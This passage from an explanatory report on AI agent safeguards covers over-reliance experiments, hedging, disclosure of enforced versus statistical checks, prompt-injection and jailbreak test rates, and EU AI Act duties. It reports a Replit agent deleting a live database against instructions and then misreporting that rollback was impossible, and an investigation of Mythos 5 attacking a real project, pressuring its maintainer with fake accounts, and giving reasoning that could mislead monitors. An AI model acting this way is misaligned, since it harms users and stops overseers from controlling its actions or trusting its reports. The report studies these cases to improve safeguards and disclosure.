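The other measure, calibration error, compares confidence with actual accuracy. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

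calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|.

If people are 80% confident in a group of answers and 55% of the answers are right, the gap is 25 percentage points. For GPT-3.5's answers, the average gap was about 29 points, mostly because participants were overconfident. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

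The overconfidence depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Today's models would do better on the same questions, and people's high confidence would be closer to the models' actual accuracy. But higher average accuracy wouldn't by itself help anyone identify the remaining wrong answers.

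A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The longer the text, the more confident people were that the answer was right. Longer text did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the answers without an explanation.

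### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues measured what people do with such answers. It gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, along with responses from a fictional AI model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

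| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers looked plausible.

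Explanations increased agreement in both columns. People also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. An explanation also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which could have exposed a mistake.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions lowered agreement, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three such responses. Kim and colleagues suggest software that highlights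 contradictions, which would help with those errors but not with wrong answers whose explanations are consistent.

Sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful participants were probably more likely to click. Other participants took the presence of links as a sign that the answer was credible.

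Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right. Compared with showing sources alone, adding an explanation raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a better model, adding the explanation would produce more right answers overall once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. But this threshold treats all mistakes as equally serious. When the assistant asks its user to approve a payment to a new account, accepting one fraudulent request can cost far more than questioning several genuine ones.

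### Legal research tools

Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Commercial products don't always manage this. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools that their vendors, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, had promoted as free of hallucinations. They ran more than 200 preregistered legal queries on these tools and on GPT-4, and checked the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools.

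These figures are from 2024 and don't show how well current products perform. But the definition of a hallucination explains why a general promise to avoid them is hard to keep. A vendor could enforce the rule "every citation links to a real case", because ordinary software can look up each cited case in a database and remove any that doesn't exist. Checking whether a case supports the sentence that cites it requires interpreting both, so it depends on a fallible judge, as the assistant's personal-data rule does. A lawyer who opens a link and finds a real case may assume somebody has checked its relevance too.

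### When hedging helps

Another possible remedy is to have the model express uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it and more likely to answer questions correctly. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain in accuracy to less over-reliance on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

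The exact wording matters a great deal. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
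| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got about 25 responses. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little. But people rejected nearly every answer that began with "not sure", and some of the answers that models hedge are correct.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges on 25 answers, 13 of them wrong, a user who rejects every hedged answer avoids 13 mistakes and loses 12 correct answers. If it hedges on 25 answers at random, the user avoids about 5 mistakes and loses about 20 correct answers. If it hedges on all 100, the user has to reject 80 correct answers or learn to ignore the hedges.

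Hedges need to match the model's chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by keeping only people's judgements of answers whose wording happened to fit the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, but the improvement appeared with all three models.

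Without guidance, models may choose unsuitable words to express how likely something is. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists a mean probability for each such phrase in GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions. The value is 1.00 for "pretty sure" and only 0.68 for "almost certain", although most readers would consider "almost certain" stronger. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may use these words more consistently.

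Even a well-matched hedge improves decisions only if the user has something better to rely on. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, people's final answers were no more accurate, although people could better tell which ones to doubt. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions, so overruling it lowered accuracy.

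The payment assistant's user is often better placed to check. If the assistant writes "I'm not sure this is your landlord's usual account", the user can find out by comparing the number with last month's payment. But if the assistant hedged on every payment, users would soon click through the hedges without reading them. Microsoft's guidance on hedging says that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and it advises developers to test them with the product's actual users.

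### What a model writes about its own safeguards

Users often ask an assistant directly what it can and can't do, and the answers are generated text like everything else it writes. "I can't access that file" could follow from at least four different situations:

- The model requested the file, and the enforcing software blocked the request.
- The model requested the file, and the tool returned an unrelated error.
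- The model never requested the file, because its training or instructions made it decline.
- The model never requested the file and is wrong about its own permissions.

The first case is the only one in which an enforced rule stopped anything. In the third and fourth cases, the same model might open the file a minute later if the request were worded differently. The statement "I followed the rule" is also weak evidence, because a model can write it even if no component has checked.

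Before their experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them took its explanations as a roughly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially when the explanations had numbered steps or sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one said ChatGPT had learned in training to produce text that looks like an explanation. A model can likewise write a tidy list of completed checks without having done them.

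Models often describe their actions correctly, particularly when a tool's result is in their context. These descriptions are useful evidence, but some are wrong, and perhaps nobody has measured how often that happens in a given product.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's company after he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). His instruction was only text in the model's input, and no software kept the agent away from the data.

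The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin later wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, and that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

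In this case the agent told the user that a protection was missing when it was there. That mistake can be as harmful as reporting a protection that doesn't exist, because a user who believes the agent may give up on the data or overwrite it by starting again.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and added a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation can work as an enforced rule if the agent has no credentials for the live database and no other route to it.

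### The model that attacked and disapproved

Testers sometimes try to predict a model's behaviour by asking what it would do, but a 2026 investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cases where the model's behaviour didn't match its answer. In an incident that AISI discovered in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was taking a test of hacking skills when it attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

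AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then examined whether better information would have stopped the model. The investigators went back to the point just before it submitted the code. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their history with a summary, so the investigators edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue, with simulated tools so it could do no harm. In others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

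With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 4% to 30% for the true rate. The explicit instruction greatly reduced attacks but didn't prevent them as an enforced rule would.

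Six of the seven models in this comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the investigators asked just whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't know enough about its training to confirm this. Either way, the payment assistant's answer to "Would you ever send money to a stranger?" is weak evidence of what it will do forty steps into a complicated errand.

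The models' reasoning during the task wasn't a reliable guide either. It mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding agent, but a human programmer who uses such an agent would have the same file. The investigators found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real, and they call the pattern "motivated reasoning".

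Reasoning like this can mislead a monitor that reads it. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning justified what it did. In its assessment of such incidents, Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Misleading reasoning may be one reason the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode did better without the agent's own messages.

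The investigation covered only hacking exercises, so it doesn't show how often a model that handles email or payments would behave this way. Much of the evidence also consists of the models' own words. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less, and Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all. But they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

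### Showing status from outside the model

AISI discovered the July incident because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The transfers were evidence that didn't depend on the models' descriptions of what they were doing. The developer of the payment assistant can give users similar evidence by displaying information from the software that enforces the rules and from the services that carry out the actions:

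| The assistant writes | Record to compare it with | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid your landlord $450." | The bank's list of transfers | Whether the invoice was genuine |
| "You're within your daily limit." | The cap program's running total | Payments by a route the program doesn't see |
| "I can't open that file." | The monitor's list of blocked requests | Whether another command could open it |
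| "I didn't share any personal data." | The sent emails and the classifier's verdicts | Personal details that the classifier missed |

The program should put this information on the screen itself, because a model's summary of the log is generated text and may contain errors. The display also needs an area where the model can't write. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the model print "✓ Verified by spending limit" in the same style as the real status messages. The agent must also have no way to edit the log. The log and the display are therefore part of what the user has to trust.

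A log covers only what its software observes. If the assistant pays through the bank's website, the cap program's total stays at zero and the display shows no spending. The bank's own list would show the payment, so records from two independent places are better than one. Even a correct record may come too late if the action can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

Users also have to look at the display, but most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source. The developer can make this easier by showing the amount from the bank's record beside the assistant's message, so the user doesn't have to open anything. A program could also alert the user when the two amounts differ. This is straightforward if the model enters the amount in a fixed field, but if the program has to find it in ordinary prose, the comparison may need another language model and will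 sometimes be wrong.

Displaying the result of a statistical check doesn't make the check more accurate. Suppose the assistant sends 14 emails and the classifier flags none. A status line that reads "no personal data sent" would come from outside the model and could still be false, because the classifier may have missed the sentence about the clinic. The log is evidence only that the classifier checked 14 emails and flagged none.

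## How to state what is enforced and what is best-effort

A log shows users what the assistant has done, but they need an accurate description of its safeguards to decide beforehand what to let it do. They usually depend on the developer for that description.

### Describing an enforced rule

A developer needs six pieces of information to describe an enforced rule. For the payment assistant's cap, they might be:

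- The rule: no bank account receives more than $500 from the assistant between one midnight and the next.
- Where it applies: the payment service checks every transfer that the assistant requests.
- What has to work: the checking code, the counter, the clock, the bank's account numbers and the administrators.
- What it doesn't cover: fraud of up to $500, one person with several accounts, and payments that the user makes without the assistant.
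- Who can change it or switch it off: two administrators acting together.
- What happens if the check fails: no transfers go out.

Product descriptions often don't make clear which safeguards are enforced. OpenAI released personal agents called Dots in September 2026. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, OpenAI described the tools Dots use for background research as read-only, which means they can't send messages or change anything in the user's apps. OpenAI also wrote that Dots start with "built-in rules" for when to ask for approval. Software can enforce a read-only limit, but "built-in rules" could mean either software that stops an action or instructions that the model usually follows. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests typing in more rules, such as never sending an email without approval. It correctly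 warns that a privacy instruction doesn't restrict what the agent can access.

A rule may also cover only one of several ways to take an action. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes a payment control for Dots. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one. But as Tom's Guide notes, a Dot can also make approved purchases with cards that the user has saved on shops' websites. OpenAI can therefore promise this check for every Wallet purchase, but the Wallet can't guarantee it for every purchase a Dot makes.

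Grok Bot, an agent from xAI, can send email and shop online. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* invites users to describe actions in plain words, such as "reply to emails for me", and mark them "ask first" or "allow automatically". It says that ask-first rules "always stop matching actions", which a user could easily take to mean that the rules are enforced. But further down, the page describes Auto Review, the component that checks the actions, as "model-based". If a model decides what counts as a match, the rules stop only the actions that the model recognises.

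xAI is clearer about who can switch the check off. When a user turns off Auto Review, the custom rules stop applying, but an administrator can lock it on for a whole team. The company also explains what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. If the request came from background work, it expires after 30 minutes and the action doesn't happen. Hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code have the opposite default, because a hook that crashes usually lets the action go ahead.

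OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives a good example of a narrow claim. The claim concerns the kind of leak that Microsoft blocked for image links, in which a web address carries private data to an attacker's server. To prevent this, OpenAI uses an index of public addresses that a separate program compiles without access to anyone's conversations. The agent can open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, it has to try another website or show the user a warning.

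OpenAI calls this "one specific guarantee", namely that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. It then lists what it doesn't guarantee, such as that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The word "quietly" matters because the user can still open an unverified link after the warning. The guarantee also covers only leaks through the address itself. Microsoft points out that an attacker can learn something just by observing whether an agent makes a particular request, even if the request contains no private data. OpenAI's guarantee, as worded, doesn't cover that kind of leak.

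### Describing a statistical check

For a statistical check, the developer needs to report:

- the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that the product uses
- what kinds of cases the test included, and how many of each
- a confidence interval for each rate
- how many attempts an attacker had at each case
- what the attacker knew and could change
- the product, the versions of the model and the check, and the date of the test

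The number of attempts can change a test's result. Reporters for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five declined at first, so a test with one prompt per chatbot would have found no failures. After two or three prompts, including one in which the supposed voter was "in a hurry", four of them listed candidates to consider.

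VentureBeat reports a similar effect for prompt injection, using Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, attackers without safeguards to overcome succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. A seller could accurately quote 0% or 78.6% for the same model, depending on where it ran and how many attempts the attacker made.

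Testers need to record when they stopped. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attacks that try to get past a model's refusals, recommends reporting the limit on responses, the number of separate searches and the stopping rule, and recording failed calls and retries. It also recommends a matched baseline. If an attack gets five answers to each request, testers should also ask the unchanged request five times. Otherwise they may credit the attack with successes that came from repetition alone.

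Most large tests use another model to judge whether each attack succeeded, and this judge sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed. If the judge misses 10% of the successes and counts 2% of the failures as successes, the testers will report 45 + 19 = 64 successes, or 6.4% instead of 5%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each subject area and each model, with counts and 95% intervals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that testers also save the judge's version, instructions and threshold, because a judge validated for one task may not work as well on another.

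### Ray's reporting standard

In July 2026, Ray proposed a minimum standard for reports on the checks around agents. It has four requirements:

- the language in which people write the rules, the outside sources that answer factual questions for the check, and any other data that the check trusts
- the miss and false-alarm rates that the check aims for
- whether the agent can see that the check has blocked it, with paired runs that could reveal a change in its behaviour
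- for any statistical guarantee, the cases used for calibration, the claim that future cases will resemble them, and the allowance for an attacker

Ray insists on miss and false-alarm rates at a chosen threshold because you can't work them out from the AUC alone. A buyer who can accept 5% misses and 10% false alarms needs to know whether the check can meet both limits at the same threshold, and two checks with the same AUC may differ on that.

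Paired runs are the requirement that product descriptions are most likely to omit. A miss rate measured on recorded actions can't include attacks that succeed only after a block, so a developer should add paired runs to the list above.

Ray's standard for evaluating guardrails leaves out some things customers need. It doesn't require a developer to disclose who can switch a guardrail off, what happens when it crashes, or which versions the developer tested. It also doesn't explicitly require a sample size or a number of attempts, although Ray reports sample sizes and intervals for the paper's own experiments.

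### Lockdown Mode, line by line

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced an optional security setting for organisations, which OpenAI extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's description of the setting gives users most of what they need to know, but some lines are easy to misread.

The central claim is that the mode "deterministically disables" certain tools that an attacker could use to steal data. "Deterministically" describes an enforced rule here, because agent mode and deep research are off whatever the model writes. Browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. If a page contains an instruction to open an attacker's address with the user's salary attached, the model may try to follow it, but the attacker's server won't receive the request.

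OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that the mode targets the final stage of data theft, when the data leaves. Injected instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and cause a wrong answer. For example, a doctored invoice could make ChatGPT report the wrong account number, and the user might then send money to that account.

OpenAI also writes that the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". It says risk remains from apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quoted the same warning in June. The warning and the word "deterministically" can both be accurate, because software can reliably turn off every tool on OpenAI's list while data can still leave by a route that isn't on it.

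Further lines limit where the mode applies:

- A user can turn it off for a single chat.
- It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- In workspaces that an organisation manages, it doesn't automatically disable every app. Administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow.
- It doesn't change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models.

An employee who sees the "Lockdown Mode" label could still have an app that posts to a page outsiders can read. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling such actions, but the label doesn't show whether they followed that advice.

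For personal accounts, OpenAI's line about apps in Lockdown Mode is hard to interpret. In *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*, Chowdhry (2026) reported in June that the mode blocked live connectors and write actions (changes that ChatGPT makes in another app). By December, OpenAI's help page described the mode as blocking these "when those actions conflict with its security protections". Chowdhry may have simplified the June text, but users can't tell from the December wording whether ChatGPT may still add an event to their calendar. OpenAI also doesn't explain what happens if part of the mode malfunctions.

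Even so, the description is better than most, because OpenAI names the harm it targets and admits that the harm can still occur. Simon Willison, who has been sceptical of AI-based protections against prompt injection, wrote "This looks really good to me" when the mode reached personal accounts (Willison, 2026). The name is probably the weakest part of the description, since "lockdown" suggests more complete protection than the mode provides, much as "private" does for browsing.

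### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI introduced the "Elevated Risk" label in the same announcement. It marks features, such as network access in Codex, that carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI offers these features outside its standard representations and warranties, according to its *Elevated Risk labels*.

The label draws attention to a setting just as a user is about to change it, and OpenAI usually provides an explanation alongside. But the label doesn't say how often attacks succeed, and a user could wrongly infer that features without it are safe from prompt injection. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides it has reduced the risk enough for general use. It gives no threshold for that decision, so a user who sees a label disappear won't know whether attacks now succeed once in 100 attempts or once in 100,000.

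OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* applies the same idea to connected apps. "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk, while "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve some actions automatically. Sending an email or making a purchase may need further review. OpenAI doesn't explain whether ordinary software or a model decides which actions are low-risk. "Always ask" is easier for users to understand because it doesn't depend on that decision.

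### Naming the product

The same model can run with different safeguards in different products, so a developer has to say which product a claim covers. A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows why. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, was testing seven chatbots on questions from voters. In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave outdated or wrong information on one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT on one in ten.

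An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG did part of its research through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. IFPG said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them comparable.

If IFPG's comparison is right, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. Anthropic's reply still matters to anyone who builds on the API, because it implies that their users may not get every protection the chat app has. With a public list of which safeguards run in the app, in the API or in both, these developers would know what they have to add, and researchers would know what they are testing. The list would also help the developer of the payment assistant, who can't assume that a model's test results from a chat app apply to the assistant.

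### Three common claims, rewritten

"Blocks prompt injection" promises more than anyone can currently deliver. In an article about its browser agent, OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge and lists forwarding a sensitive email and sending money among the possible results. Its advice on designing agents is to limit the harm from manipulation that succeeds, as well as trying to detect it. A seller with an enforced cap could write:

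> A malicious email may still mislead the assistant. If it does, software outside the model stops the assistant from sending any account more than $500 a day.

If the product also has a detector, its error rates belong in a separate sentence.

"99% safe" doesn't specify what the 99% is a share of. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, an assistant with no safeguards at all is 99.9% safe when the seller counts actions. If the figure is a share of attacks, attackers will look for the ones that work, which is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security. An accurate version might be:

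> In October 2026, 10 of 1,000 malicious emails got past our detector (1%, 95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%). The testers tried each email once and could not revise it.

The second sentence warns readers that a persistent attacker may do better. The seller would need another test to say how much better.

"The AI will never send your data" can't be true of an assistant that writes email, because nearly every useful email contains something about its user. The developer has to specify which data, which recipients and which routes the promise covers. If the assistant has no way to send anything, the claim could be:

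> In read-only mode, the assistant has no tool that can send email, make payments or open web addresses. Our servers still process your messages.

If it can send email, the developer has to describe the filter:

> The assistant can send personal data to anyone on your approved list. For other recipients, a filter looks for personal data and misses about 4 in 100 emails that contain it.

### The assistant's disclosure at three lengths

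A developer can put all of this together for the payment assistant. The test figures below are invented, but a real disclosure would need the same items. The user's version should appear beside the button that connects the assistant to the bank:

> The assistant can send up to $500 a day to any one account, including a fraudster's. Its privacy filter misses about 4 in 100 emails that contain personal details, or more if someone is trying to trick it.

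This version omits the revocation rule, which users need only when they switch off the assistant's access. A message on that switch could read, "The assistant can't send anything new, but you can't recall what it has already sent."

An administrator has to choose settings and respond when something breaks, so the next version includes more detail:

| | Transfer cap | Access switch | Personal-data filter |
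|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Enforced | Enforced | Best-effort; software enforces the approved list and the filter's verdict |
| What it does | Blocks a transfer that would take an account above $500 in a day | Blocks all email and transfers after the user revokes access | Holds emails to unapproved addresses if they seem to contain personal data |
| Where it runs | Payment gateway | Payment and email gateways | Email gateway |
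| Errors | None if the assumptions hold | None if the assumptions hold | Misses 4% of emails with personal data; holds 2% of harmless ones; does worse under attack |
| Not covered | Fraud within the cap; one person with several accounts | Anything already sent; information the assistant has already stored | Approved recipients; notes attached to payments |
| Who can change it | Two administrators together | The user | Two administrators; the user can release a held email |
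| If the check fails | No transfers go out | Nothing goes out | The email waits for the user |

The entry about stored information reflects a gap in real products. Tom's Guide reports that disconnecting an app from a Dot stops new access through that connection but doesn't erase what the Dot has already stored.

An auditor needs to know what could make the claims false. For the two enforced rules, the assumptions are:

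1. Every email and transfer from the assistant goes through the gateways. The assistant has no other email account and no browser session at the bank.
2. The bank's account numbers identify recipients correctly, and the gateway sends exactly the amount that it has checked.
3. The database checks and updates each total in one step and keeps the totals when it restarts.
4. The assistant can't change the clock, the settings or the record of whether access is on. The day changes at midnight.
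5. No two administrators act together against the user, and nobody has stolen the passwords of two administrators.
6. The operating system, the hardware and the bank's payment interface work as their makers describe.

The filter relies on the same gateways, and its error rates come from tests:

| Test | Cases | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office emails with personal data | 1,000 | 40 missed (4%) | 3.0% to 5.4% |
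| Office emails without personal data | 5,000 | 100 held (2%) | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| Attacks, one attempt each | 60 | 9 succeeded (15%) | 8% to 26% |
| The same attacks, up to 20 attempts each | 60 | 33 succeeded (55%) | 42% to 67% |

The notes to the table would read roughly as follows. The developer tested version 3.2 of the filter in November 2026, at a threshold of 0.5 and on English emails only. Two people labelled each email, and a third settled disagreements. In the attacks, the testers controlled the wording of the outgoing email, as a hijacked model would. They knew the threshold, could see whether each attempt had worked, and stopped at the first success or after 20 attempts. The assistant can see that the filter has held an email but not why. The developer also ran 400 tasks both with and without the filter, and 21 leaks happened only without it and three only with it.

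A filter that a persistent attacker gets past more than half the time is a poor defence for medical records. Given these attack results, an administrator at a clinic or a law firm might choose the enforceable rule instead and block all email to unapproved addresses.

The developer has to repeat the filter tests after changing the filter, the threshold or the assistant's model, since a new model may phrase its emails differently. A new model doesn't affect the claim about the cap unless it comes with new tools that bypass the gateway.

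### Will anyone read it?

Most users probably won't read past the first line. Most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source, and even the best explanations of private browsing helped only slightly. The user's version therefore has to contain the facts most likely to change what they do. For the payment assistant, those facts are that a fraudster can still receive money and that the filter sometimes fails.

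The longer versions can help even people who never read them, because those who do can act on the details. An administrator who knows that the cap allows payments to several accounts can add a limit on the daily total. A researcher who knows the test conditions can repeat the test and publish a different result. Ji and colleagues published a different result for Claude Code's auto mode, though they used a different kind of test.

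Only some of the advice on wording has support from experiments with users:

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name the people or leaks that a protection doesn't stop | Tested for private browsing and differential privacy |
| Express a risk as a frequency, such as 4 in 100 | Tested for differential privacy |
| Put the main facts on the screen, not behind a link | Partly tested: most people in one experiment opened no links |
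| Show warnings rarely, so that people don't click through them | Mostly reasoned; studies of approval prompts point the same way |
| Use one risk label across all products | Reasoned |
| State who can switch a rule off and what happens when it fails | Reasoned |
| Report attempts, type of attacker, versions and dates | Reasoned, mainly for expert readers |
| Write separate versions for users, administrators and auditors | Reasoned |

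OpenAI argues that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings, but presents no measurements. Advice based on reasoning alone may still be right. A developer could test it by showing people the disclosure and asking what the assistant could still do wrong.

### Does candour help attackers?

Publishing a safeguard's limits gives attackers some help. A fraudster who knows about the $500 cap will ask for $499. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) describes a commercial classifier whose maker, TypeSafe, publishes a recommended list of questions for screening each input, so an attacker doesn't have to guess them.

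But the cap holds even against a fraudster who knows the exact figure. A developer should assume that attackers will learn how a classifier works too, since anyone who can buy the product can try messages until one gets through. Ray's bound for attacked classifiers therefore assumes an adversary who knows both the scoring method and the threshold. If a classifier works only while its design is secret, its measured miss rate could stop being accurate once somebody discovers the design.

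Developers can still withhold some details. Customers can use a miss rate of 55% after 20 attempts to judge how far to rely on the filter, but attackers can't learn from it what to write. The exact wording of a successful attack is much more useful to an attacker than to a customer, so the developer can share it privately with the auditor until there is a fix. TypeSafe, by contrast, lists nine known weaknesses of its classifier and measures none of them, according to *Same Attack, Different Judge*. Attackers therefore learn where to start, while customers can't tell how often the classifier will fail.

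## What the law requires of safety and accuracy claims

Developers can't always choose what to disclose about a safeguard. Some laws require companies to report how well a system works, but these apply mainly to high-risk systems and to the developers of the most powerful models. Other laws forbid misleading statements about almost anything a company sells, including the email and payment assistant.

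### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

Article 13 requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that customers can expect, as well as any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also describe foreseeable situations, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, if a filter for job applications does worse on CVs in Polish, the employer who buys it should learn this from the instructions, though the applicants probably won't see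 them.

Neither article distinguishes enforced limits from measured performance. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and mentions fail-safe plans only as an option. A provider could probably comply by declaring 97% accuracy for the whole system, without explaining that one part is a fixed limit and another is a classifier.

The choice of metric also matters, because a filter that never flags anything can still score high on accuracy if forged diplomas are rare. Article 15 doesn't prescribe particular metrics, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to keep this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals help courts interpret the Act but don't create duties of their own.

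These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Those standards could require separate miss and false-alarm rates, which would make the declarations much more useful.

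The payment assistant probably won't count as high-risk even then, because the Act's list focuses on areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The assistant's users have to rely mostly on laws against misleading claims.

### Evolv and "all weapons"

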